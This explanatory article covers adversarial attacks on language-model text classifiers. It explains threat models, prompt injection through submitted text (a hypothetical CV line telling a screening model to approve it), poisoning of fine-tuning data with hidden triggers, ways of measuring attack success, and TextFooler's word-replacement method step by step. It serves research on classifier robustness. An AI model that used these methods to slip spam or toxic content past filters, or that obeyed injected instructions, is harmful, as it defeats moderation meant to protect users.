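# Adversarial attacks on language models used as text classifiers

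## How a language model classifies text, and where an attacker can intervene

Text classification assigns a passage of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or positive or negative. Developers now often use large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this task. An LLM learns from very large collections of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An LLM classifier is an LLM that a developer has instructed or trained to answer with a label. An adversarial attack on an LLM classifier changes the text, or something else the model reads with it, so that the model gives the wrong label even though the right label has not changed. The altered text is called an adversarial example.

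People attack classifiers because a label often decides what happens to a text. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who try to get past spam filters, automated moderation on social networks and toxicity detection on comment pages, and its experiments also cover fake news. *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds advertisements for illegal goods, and negative reviews on sites that filter out negative texts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the hypothetical example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV that tells the screening model to approve it.

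Attacks on text classifiers predate LLMs. A typical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, and added the weights up. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues warned that a classifier can get worse quickly after deployment as its adversaries learn to defeat it. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming recalls two attacks that he presented in 2004. Random padding got only 0.04% of the altered messages through. Tracking which messages arrived revealed a set of words that worked, but this required sending 10,000 messages to a single user. Lowd and Meek measured how much such feedback helps in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Without feedback, a spammer needed up to 150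 added words to get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed 30.

### Three ways to make a classifier

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defined the terms that researchers still use. In zero-shot classification, the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language, such as "say whether this film review is positive or negative", but no examples. Few-shot classification adds labelled examples, called demonstrations, to the prompt. For film reviews, the prompt contains several reviews with their correct labels, followed by the review to classify. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window (the stretch of text a model can process at once). Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers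 set during training, so the demonstrations influence the prediction only while they are in the prompt. Many researchers call this in-context learning.

Fine-tuning does change the model. The developer trains it further on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared two forms of it. One adds a classification head, a small extra layer that sits on top of the model. The model turns the text *x* into a list of numbers *s(x)*, taken from its internal state at the last token, and the head computes a score for every label:

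$$z(x) = W\,s(x) + b$$

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and a small set of weights added inside the model. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the other form, the model still generates text, and the developer trains it on pairs of prompts and answers until it generates the correct label.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the two forms on a collection of patents with five classes and found no statistically significant difference in performance. A three-billion-parameter Llama model with a head reached an F1 score of 0.860 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect), and a larger Mistral model that wrote its labels reached 0.853. The model with the head required training only 12 million parameters, compared with 168 million for the other.

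Which of the three methods classifies best depends on the task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that LLMs given only an instruction matched or beat an older, smaller type of model that had been fine-tuned for sentiment. On genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines, the fine-tuned models beat most of the LLMs. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) found a clearer ranking on German survey answers, with zero-shot last, few-shot better, and fine-tuning a GPT model adding another 16 points of F1. These results don't support a general rule, and the literature review in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) also found no consensus. The choice of method matters for security because it determines which materials shape the label and are therefore worth tampering with.

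### The prompt and the decision rule

He and colleagues write the prompt of a few-shot classifier as three pieces joined end to end:

$$P = [\,t;\ D;\ x\,]$$

Here *t* is the task instruction, *D* the set of demonstrations and *x* the text that needs a label. For a zero-shot classifier *D* is empty. The model *M* assigns a probability to each label *y* in the permitted list *Y*, and the classifier picks the label with the highest one:

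$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} M(y \mid P)$$

The probability depends on *P*, the whole prompt, and *x* is only one part of it.

Suppose a model is instructed to label the one-line film review "Two hours long, and I felt every minute" as "positive" or "negative". It gives "negative" a probability of 0.48 as the next token, "positive" 0.16, and all other tokens a combined 0.36. (These numbers are invented.) He and colleagues rescale the label probabilities to sum to one. Dividing each by their total, 0.64, gives 0.75 for "negative" and 0.25 for "positive", so the classifier correctly answers "negative".

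Now suppose someone rewords the review: "It runs for two hours, and I noticed each minute go by." A human reader finds the same complaint in it, but the new sentence no longer contains a familiar idiom for boredom. The model's probabilities might move to 0.27 for "negative" and 0.33 for "positive". Rescaled, these become 0.45 and 0.55, so the label changes to "positive". The rewording only had to raise the rescaled probability of "positive" above 0.5, which did not require making the review look enthusiastic. Changing the model's label while keeping the message the same for people is semantic manipulation.

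The attacker can instead leave the review alone and put different demonstrations in front of it. This changes *D*, and therefore *P*, so the same calculation can produce a different label. This is one form of context manipulation, which covers any change to what the model reads besides the passage itself. Adding material to the submitted text, such as a paragraph on an unrelated subject after the review, also counts.

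Even without an attack, a language model's classifications depend heavily on the context around the text. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) used SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, to compare ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.2% accuracy with the bare prompts and 85.4% with the fuller ones. Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the problem to low label probabilities. After a bare prompt, the model may give both labels almost no probability because another remark about the film is a more likely continuation, so the choice between them is close to random. However, two other Llama models did worse with the fuller prompts on the same reviews.

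Demonstrations also helped. With two per class, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the bare prompts rose from 84.8% to 95.1%, and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. He and colleagues tried up to 128 demonstrations on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters and usually got the best accuracy with 16 to 32, but DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, did best with none.

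Classifiers also differ in how they get a label from the model's output. Some compare token probabilities, as in the example above, while others let the model write a reply and search it for a label. In their experiments, Pecher and colleagues counted a reply that contained both labels, or neither, as having no label. Anyone who runs a filter this way has to decide what happens to such texts. If the filter lets unlabelled messages through, an attacker can succeed by preventing the model from giving a clear label, as well as by making it give the wrong one.

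### One stream of tokens

The semicolons in the formula for *P* mark divisions that the model does not have. Developers usually put headings or separators between the instruction, the demonstrations and the text, but these markers are ordinary tokens to the model. An LLM processes every token in its context with the same attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on information from others. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), nothing in that mechanism separates instructions from data.

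David C contrasts LLMs with databases, which can keep a command and a user's input apart by design, so that the input never runs as a command, whatever it contains. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far. Separators, role labels and written warnings are still worth having, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they are not a hard security boundary.

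A submitted text can affect its own label in two ways. Its wording is the evidence the model should use to choose the label. The text can also take on a role in the prompt that the developer didn't intend, for instance when a sentence in a review resembles an instruction or another demonstration. If the model follows such a sentence as an instruction, this is prompt injection, to which chatbots are also vulnerable.

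Training can weaken the second effect, so the LLMON paper's claim that any token can influence the model equally is too strong for current models. Sultana and colleagues found GPT-4o much more resistant to injected instructions than Llama-3-70B. They attribute the gap to OpenAI training GPT-4o to rank the developer's instructions above the user's input, whereas Llama-3-70B treats the two as a single text. David C's caution still applies, because this training adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not inherently make.

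The first effect is harder to remove, because a classifier has to use a text's wording to classify it. Sultana and colleagues also attacked the same two models with rewritten messages that contained no instructions, and many of those worked on both. A classification head can only return a label from its list, and it may need no written instruction that a submitted text could override, but changing the wording still changes *s(x)* and therefore the scores.

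### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and can observe. Success rates from different threat models are not comparable because feedback makes attacks much easier, as Lowd and Meek's spam figures show.

The best-informed attacker has the model's weights. Researchers call this a white-box attack, and He and colleagues give its general form:

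$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\, L(M(x'),\, y) - \lambda\, d(x, x') \,\big]$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label *y*. The attacker looks for an altered text *x'* that makes the loss large. The second term penalizes changes to the original text. In it, *d* measures the distance between the two texts, and *λ* sets how strong the penalty is. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes raise the loss fastest instead of finding them by trial and error. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama, but they still may not know the instruction and demonstrations that a particular website puts in front of the text.

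Every other case is a black-box attack. If the classifier reveals its label probabilities, the attacker can change a word, see the probability of the correct label fall from 0.75 to 0.68, keep the change and try the next word. Many classifiers return only the label. *Label Forensics* (2025) defines this hard-label access as the ability to send sentences and see which class comes back, without confidence scores or any view of the model's interior. The attacker then can't distinguish a change that brings the text almost to the boundary from one that has no effect. Sultana and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who may not know which LLM the target runs and may have to practise on a different one.

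The most restricted attacker cannot query the target. He et al. argue that this is the realistic case for spam, because a flood of test messages would raise an alarm and get the sender blocked. Such an attacker has to rely on general knowledge of how LLMs behave or build a substitute model. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker trains a local model on public data, works out the alterations against that model, and sends the results to a target never seen before. This attack succeeds only if the adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also work against a model they were not built on.

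What the attacker can change depends partly on how the developer made the classifier.

| Point of entry | Classifiers exposed | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted text | All | Anyone who sends a message, posts a comment or uploads a document |
| The demonstrations | Few-shot | Someone whose texts or labels enter the pool from which the developer picks examples |
| Other context in the prompt | Any whose prompt holds more than the text itself, such as earlier comments or search results | Whoever writes that material |
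| The training data | Fine-tuned | Someone who contributes labelled examples, for instance by reporting messages as spam |

Unlike the other attacks, tampering with training data happens before the classifier goes into use. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) considers an attack in which someone poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model gives a chosen label to any text containing a hidden trigger.

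An attacker with access to one point of entry may not have access to the others. A person who posts a film review usually controls only the review and can perhaps see whether the site published it. The company that runs the site can test its classifier with every advantage in the table, and also with the weights if it owns the model. Testing with this much access may find weaknesses that no outsider could easily exploit. But a test that allows only a handful of submissions may miss weaknesses that a patient spammer with many accounts would find.

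## What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the model's label changes from right to wrong and the correct label stays the same. Let *f(x)* be the label that the classifier gives a text *x*, and let *g(x)* be the correct label, meaning the one that careful readers would choose under the classifier's own labelling rules. An altered text *x'* is an adversarial example if

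$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x') = g(x), \qquad f(x') \neq g(x')$$

Anyone who knows the correct label can check the first and last conditions by running the classifier on both texts. Checking the middle condition requires a judgement about the altered text, and many published attacks don't meet that condition.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested TextFooler, a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until the label changes. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind chatbots. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label changed from positive to negative. TextFooler counts this as a success, but most readers would also call the new review negative, so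 BERT was right both times. Another review advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. When a stricter version of the program changed "film" to "films", BERT's label wrongly changed from negative to positive.

### When the correct label is unclear

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but there are exceptions. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label.

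An attack can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) describes a sentence from a news article that a classifier had correctly marked as propaganda. An attack changed the first word from "Despite" to "Given", which altered the sentence's logic. The sentence still accused political opponents of hysteria, so the propaganda label still applied, but the classifier no longer assigned it.

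Whether an attack succeeded sometimes depends on how the developer defines the label. Suppose a comment calls a film director a talentless idiot. Someone rewrites it to say that the director has yet to show much talent, and a toxicity filter lets it through. The filter was right if the site's rules forbid only abusive language, but wrong if they forbid any belittling remark about a person. A tester therefore has to settle the labelling rules before anyone alters the texts.

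Editing a sarcastic text can change its correct label. "What a triumph. I only checked my watch nine times" is a negative review, although its first sentence reads as praise. Without the second sentence, it becomes a positive review, so a model that answers "positive" is correct. A smaller change might leave the sarcasm obvious to some readers but hide it from others. In that case, the best a tester can do is ask several people who have not seen the original to label the text, and record how many choose each label.

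An edited spam message can still be spam but no longer be useful to the sender. Suppose a spammer removes the link from an advertisement for a streaming service to get it past the filter. The message is still unsolicited advertising, so under most rules the filter was wrong to let it through. But if the recipient has no way to reach the seller, the sender gains nothing. Przybyła and colleagues consider an attack a failure when the changes are so large that they defeat the text's original purpose. This message should count as a miss in a test of the classifier's accuracy, but it should be left out of an estimate of the harm to users.

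Besides preserved meaning, Morris and colleagues list other requirements an attacker may have, such as correct grammar, a limit on how many characters change, and a text that does not look altered. Which of these matter depends on the situation. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, whereas people who download a pirated document know someone has altered it and don't mind. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) sets similar requirements and notes that many attacks on single words do not meet them. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attacks it tested fooled the classifier, but often with unnatural language and without properly preserving the original label.

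### Checking meaning with embeddings

The cheapest way to check meaning is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two lists *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An attack program sets a minimum similarity and discards any change that scores below it.

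Choosing the minimum similarity is difficult. TextFooler required a similarity of only 0.5 between a word and its replacement. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28. The researchers then used human ratings to find stricter thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose to about 4 on all three sets of reviews that they showed to people.

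With these rules in place, TextFooler rarely succeeded. On short film reviews its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and across five datasets it fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the rules about meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, success on the film reviews rose to 52.9%. Removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

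Loose thresholds can also make one attack look better than another. The TextFooler paper reported higher success rates than an earlier attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine promising word changes. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules, the older one did slightly better. Its success rate was 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's thresholds, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser rules, but its search also needed far fewer queries to the classifier, while the genetic algorithm sent more than 40 times as many.

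Even a strict similarity threshold can accept a tiny edit that changes the facts. Przybyła and colleagues found an example in a fact-checking task, where the classifier had to decide whether a passage supported a claim. The passage gave 1986 as the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987, which made a true claim false. The classifier was therefore right to change its answer, even though the two versions were almost identical. A strict threshold can also reject a faithful rewording that uses very different words.

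### Language models and people as judges

Another option is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, compared ChatGPT with three English teachers. They took 100 pairs of original and altered news headlines from each of three word-replacement programs, and asked ChatGPT and the teachers how strongly they agreed that the altered headline kept the original's meaning.

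| Attack program | Teachers' average (1 to 5) | ChatGPT's average (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT was more lenient on all three, by as much as 0.69 points for BAE. It agreed with the teachers that BAE preserved the meaning best, and it gave a perfect 5 when both headlines were identical. A judge like this can help compare attacks, but a pass mark that suits human raters would accept too many bad examples. These results come from an early version of ChatGPT, so testers using a newer model should compare its ratings with people's again. Using the same model as both classifier and judge is also risky, since a wording that misleads it in one role may mislead it in the other.

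Human raters also make errors, and their ratings depend on the question they are asked. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The raters in Morris and colleagues' study gave the same attack only 2.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning. The wording of the question may explain part of this gap. Morris and colleagues object that studies often ask how "similar" two texts are, and people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning.

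Small panels can also make attacks look better at preserving meaning than they are. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five evaluators compared 100 altered prompts with their originals and judged at least 85% of them equivalent for each type of alteration. These prompts were instructions to the model, not texts for it to classify. The evaluators also saw both versions together, so they knew from the original what the altered version was supposed to mean.

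Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study. They used nine word-replacement attacks on film and business reviews, and 378 people rated more than 3,000 original and altered texts. For the main question, participants read one text at a time and decided whether it was positive or negative. They disagreed with the original label on 28.1% of the altered reviews, but also on 11.2% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore added about 17 percentage points of disagreement. Without the unaltered reviews for comparison, the attacks would have appeared to cause all 28.

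Results for individual attacks varied widely around the average. Participants gave the original label to 87.5% of the texts from the best attack but only 55.4% of those from the two worst, when guessing would give about 50%. The number of altered words did not measurably affect whether participants chose the original label, so limiting the number of changes can't replace a human check.

BAE was one of the two worst attacks in this study, although Chiang and Lee's teachers had rated it best, possibly because the tasks differed. BAE uses a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence, and "wonderful" and "dreadful" both fit in "a ___ film". Swapping one for the other reverses the sentiment of a review, but it doesn't change the topic of a headline about a football match. A check on one task may therefore be weak evidence about the same attack on another.

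The studies' findings on TextFooler also seem to conflict, but both can be true because a review can change in meaning and still keep its label. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often failed to preserve meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the original label to 85.9% of its reviews, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered ones. An altered complaint about a film, for example, may say something different and still be a complaint. That may satisfy someone who only wants negative reviews to stay on a website. The low success rates under strict rules are more relevant to a spammer who has to communicate a particular offer.

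Readers may also notice that something is wrong with a text. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones. This matters if a moderator reads the text after the classifier has processed it. The study covered only word-replacement attacks on English reviews of at most 50 words, so its figures do not apply to texts that an LLM has entirely rewritten.

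### Different meanings of "attack success rate"

Once a tester has decided which altered texts are valid, there are several ways to count the successes. Suppose a classifier has to find negative reviews, and a test contains 100 of them. It labels 80 correctly and misses 20. An attacker then alters all 100. Of the 80 that the classifier had right, 40 now get the wrong label. Of the 20 it had missed, 5 happen to get the right one. The classifier therefore finds 45 negative reviews after the attack. (These numbers are invented.)

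| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in recall | 80% − 45% | 35 points |
| Drop in recall, relative to clean recall | 35 ÷ 80 | 44% |
| All texts whose label changed | (40 + 5) ÷ 100 | 45% |
| Correctly classified texts that flip | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% |
| Altered texts that end up with the wrong label | 55 ÷ 100 | 55% |

All five results describe the same attack, and a paper could present more than one of them as its attack success rate (ASR). A common definition starts from the texts that the classifier originally got right and gives the share that flip:

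$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\text{texts that go from right to wrong}}{\text{texts that were right before the attack}}$$

He and colleagues object that this can mislead when the classifier is poor. If it finds only 10 of 100 negative reviews and the attack flips all 10, the ASR is 100%, although the attack has hidden only 10 more reviews than the classifier would have missed anyway. They define ASR as the drop in recall:

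$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{drop}} = \mathrm{Recall}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Recall}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here "clean" refers to the unaltered texts and "adv" to the altered ones. The result can be negative, because clumsy changes sometimes make a text easier to classify. It also can't be larger than the clean recall, so even a perfect attack on a weak classifier gets a low score. He and colleagues therefore add a relative version:

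$$\mathrm{rASR} = \frac{\mathrm{Recall}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Recall}_{\text{adv}}}{\mathrm{Recall}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The relative drop differs from the flip rate only because of texts that go from wrong to right. In the example, those 5 texts make the relative drop 44%, compared with a flip rate of 50%. An attacker who can query the classifier has no reason to alter a text that is already misclassified, so the two measures agree. An attacker who alters every message without feedback will sometimes cause a misclassified text to be classified correctly, and the measures then differ.

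Accuracy loss is simpler to define. It is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, minus the share it labels correctly afterwards. This loss can be small even when the attack is serious.

### How class balance hides an attack

He and colleagues' toxicity classifier, which uses Llama 3.1 8B with 32 demonstrations, is an example of this. On unaltered text, it caught 88.4% of toxic comments (a recall of 0.884) and wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.076). Under an attack that adds misleading claims to the text, at the best setting the researchers found, recall fell to 0.192. This is an absolute drop of 0.692 and a relative drop of 78.3%.

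Accuracy depends on these rates and on the share of comments that are toxic, written *π* below. With recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \pi R + (1 - \pi)(1 - F)$$

People who write harmless comments have no reason to evade the classifier, so we can assume that attackers alter only toxic ones. *F* then stays at 0.076, and accuracy falls by *π* times the drop in recall.

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
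|---|---|---|
| Recall on toxic comments | 88.4% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy if half of all comments are toxic | 90.4% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy if 1 comment in 100 is toxic | 92.4% | 91.7% |

The attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by 34.6 points on a balanced test set, but by only 0.7 points on a website where 1 comment in 100 is toxic. An operator could easily mistake the smaller drop for normal variation.

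Out of 10,000 comments on such a website, 100 are toxic. The filter catches about 88 of them before the attack and about 19 during it. The attack does not change the filter's results on the other 9,900 comments, which are harmless, so overall accuracy stays high. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on this website but would catch no toxic comments.

The false positive rate matters to the people who review the flagged comments. The filter flags about 752 harmless comments with or without the attack, but the share of flagged comments that are toxic falls from roughly one in ten before the attack to one in forty during it.

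Some tests alter both toxic and harmless texts. Accuracy then also falls when the classifier labels harmless texts as toxic, and if harmless texts are common, these errors can make up most of the drop. They harm people whose comments the site wrongly blocks, but they don't help anyone get a toxic comment through. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often toxic comments get through.

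### A score that includes meaning

None of these measures shows how much an attack changed the text. Przybyła and colleagues designed the BODEGA benchmark to include this. It tests classifiers on four kinds of misinformation task: news from strongly partisan sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that a given passage supports or refutes, and rumours on social media. Each altered text gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the product of three parts:

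$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic} \times \text{character}$$

The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning. For longer texts, BODEGA matches the sentences of the two versions and averages their scores. The character score uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other:

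$$\text{character} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

In this formula |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the texts in characters. Changing "film" to "films" lengthened the review by one character, to 54, so its character score is 1 − 1/54, or about 0.98. If the pair's BLEURT score were 0.90 (an invented figure), the full score would be 0.88. If the label had stayed the same, the full score would be 0. An attack's result is its average score over all the texts it tried to alter.

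The score distinguishes between attacks that change similar shares of labels. On partisan news, a program that paraphrases whole sentences changed 82% of the decisions but scored 0.00 because it kept almost nothing of the original articles. TextFooler changed 77% and scored 0.34. BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, was the strongest attack on this task, changing 90% and scoring 0.56. These figures are averages over four classifiers.

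The character score is low for paraphrases that keep the meaning but use different words, such as "I noticed each minute go by" for "I felt every minute". BODEGA is therefore better suited to attacks that change a few words or letters than to free paraphrasing.

Przybyła and colleagues also used BODEGA to test whether larger models are harder to fool. They compared BiLSTM, a small neural network trained from scratch, with fine-tuned versions of BERT and of Google's Gemma (two billion and seven billion parameters). The table gives the highest BODEGA score that any of eight attacks reached against each classifier, so a lower number means a more robust classifier. They ran the attacks only on misinformation that the classifier had originally detected.

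| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was more robust than either Gemma model on three of the four tasks. The largest gap was in fact checking, where the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are not necessarily safer, and that a smaller model may be better where people have a reason to attack it.

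The evidence for preferring small models is limited. On partisan news, Gemma 7B was by far the hardest to fool, and its lead over BERT there was larger than any lead BERT had elsewhere. The researchers also trained the Gemma models with a method that uses fewer resources by updating few weights and storing numbers less precisely, so size was not the only difference. All four classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples of each task, and the largest is small by today's standards, so the results do not show how a current LLM would do with only an instruction or a few demonstrations.

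The choice of texts to attack also changed the scores. In a second set of tests, the attacks could alter any text, and any change of decision counted, even from wrong to right. The best score against Gemma 7B on rumours was then 0.21, compared with 0.44 when only rumours the model had detected were attacked. On partisan news, the best score was higher for all texts (0.45) than for detected ones (0.31).

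BODEGA gives attackers more help than most real filters would. Attackers see the classifier's numerical score after each attempt, know its general design and training data, and can send as many queries as they like. The best attack on Gemma 7B needed about 110 queries per text for propaganda sentences, but about 2,300 for partisan news articles, which are much longer. A website that limits submissions might stop the attack on news articles even if its classifier were no more robust than Gemma 7B.

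A high BODEGA score does not guarantee that the original label is still correct. Przybyła and colleagues examined 80 of the highest-scoring examples from BERT-ATTACK against BiLSTM, 20 for each task. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumours and five were fact-checking claims, where a single name or number can decide whether a claim is true. One was a news article, a type of text that tends to repeat its message, and none were propaganda sentences. Because these were the best-scoring examples, the share among all successful attacks could well be higher.

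### Figures that a report should give

The most useful figures are recall and the false positive rate, before and during the attack, with the number of texts in each class. Readers can use them to calculate the absolute and relative drops in recall, and the accuracy for their own share of toxic or spam messages. They can't calculate recall and the false positive rate from a single attack success rate (ASR) or accuracy figure. Both sets of figures should come from the same prompt and model version, because changing the prompt alone can change the labels.

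A report also needs to explain how the tester counted:

- which texts the attack altered, and whether they include texts that the classifier had already got wrong;
- the formula behind any figure called ASR;
- how many queries the attacker made for each text, and whether a text counts as a success if any one of several attempts works;
- what happens to answers without a valid label, which He and colleagues count as wrong.

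The remaining figure is the share of successful examples whose correct label is unchanged. To measure it, several people should label the altered texts without seeing the originals. They should also label some unaltered texts in the same session, to show how often they disagree on those. If the attacker needs to convey a particular message, a second group should compare the two versions and judge whether the message is still there. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's label on 80 of 100 correctly classified negative reviews, and the raters find that 60 of the 80 are still negative. The attack's success rate is 60%, because the other 20 reviews had changed sentiment and the classifier was right about them.

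## Changes to single words and characters

An attacker who controls only the submitted text can start with very small edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym or changing a letter. TextFooler, the word-replacement program from the previous section, finds such edits by checking how each one changes the classifier's output. This method helps explain why it did so well against older classifiers and does much worse when the attacker gets no feedback.

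### How TextFooler chooses its edits

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who can't see the model's weights but can query the model freely and read its confidence scores. The program first finds out which words matter. It removes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If *F(x)* is that score for the full text, and *x* without word *i* is written $x_{\setminus i}$, the importance of the word is

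$$I_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

If removing a word changes the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It skips common function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

The program then works down the ranking. For each word it collects up to 50 others with similar embeddings and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence, discards any that changes the sentence's embedding too much, and queries the classifier with the rest. If any version flips the label, the program picks the flipped version closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word.

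Suppose a classifier gives the review "A tedious film with a predictable ending" a score of 0.90 for "negative" (all numbers here are invented). The score is 0.62 without "tedious", 0.75 without "predictable" and 0.89 without "film". "Tedious" has the highest importance, 0.28, so the program replaces it first. "Wearisome" lowers the score to 0.84, and "slow" lowers it to 0.66. Neither flips the label, so the program keeps "slow", although "wearisome" is closer in meaning. It then changes "predictable" to "foreseeable", which lowers the score to 0.46 and flips the label to "positive". The new review, "A slow film with a foreseeable ending", is still a complaint. But a program that chooses synonyms by the drop in score rather than by closeness in meaning can move further from the original with each replacement, which helps to explain how "ride" became "motorbike".

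Jin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. These are the results for a fine-tuned BERT:

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
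| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The fall in accuracy on short film reviews corresponds to an attack success rate of 86.6%, which Morris and colleagues later cut to 10.6% by applying stricter rules. Jin and colleagues' own judges were more generous, giving the altered reviews the same label as the originals in 92% of cases. The program had built the examples they checked to fool an older type of neural network.

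The fake news figure combines two tasks of very different difficulty. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier and much harder to make a fake one look real. Someone spreading false stories needs to do the second, so the fall in accuracy overstates how much the program would help them.

Most of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. On news topics, it fell to 80.8% instead of 12.5%. The ranking depends on confidence scores, so it helps little against a classifier that returns only a label.

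### Misspellings and look-alike characters

Other programs alter letters instead of whole words. DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, also look for influential words first, then make small spelling changes. BadCharacter (2022) uses characters that are invisible or look the same as ordinary ones.

These edits affect a model and a person differently because a language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A common word is often a single token that appeared many times in the training data. If a letter is missing, the word may be split into several tokens that rarely occur together, which gives the model less information about what the word means. A person usually recognises the word anyway and may not notice the error.

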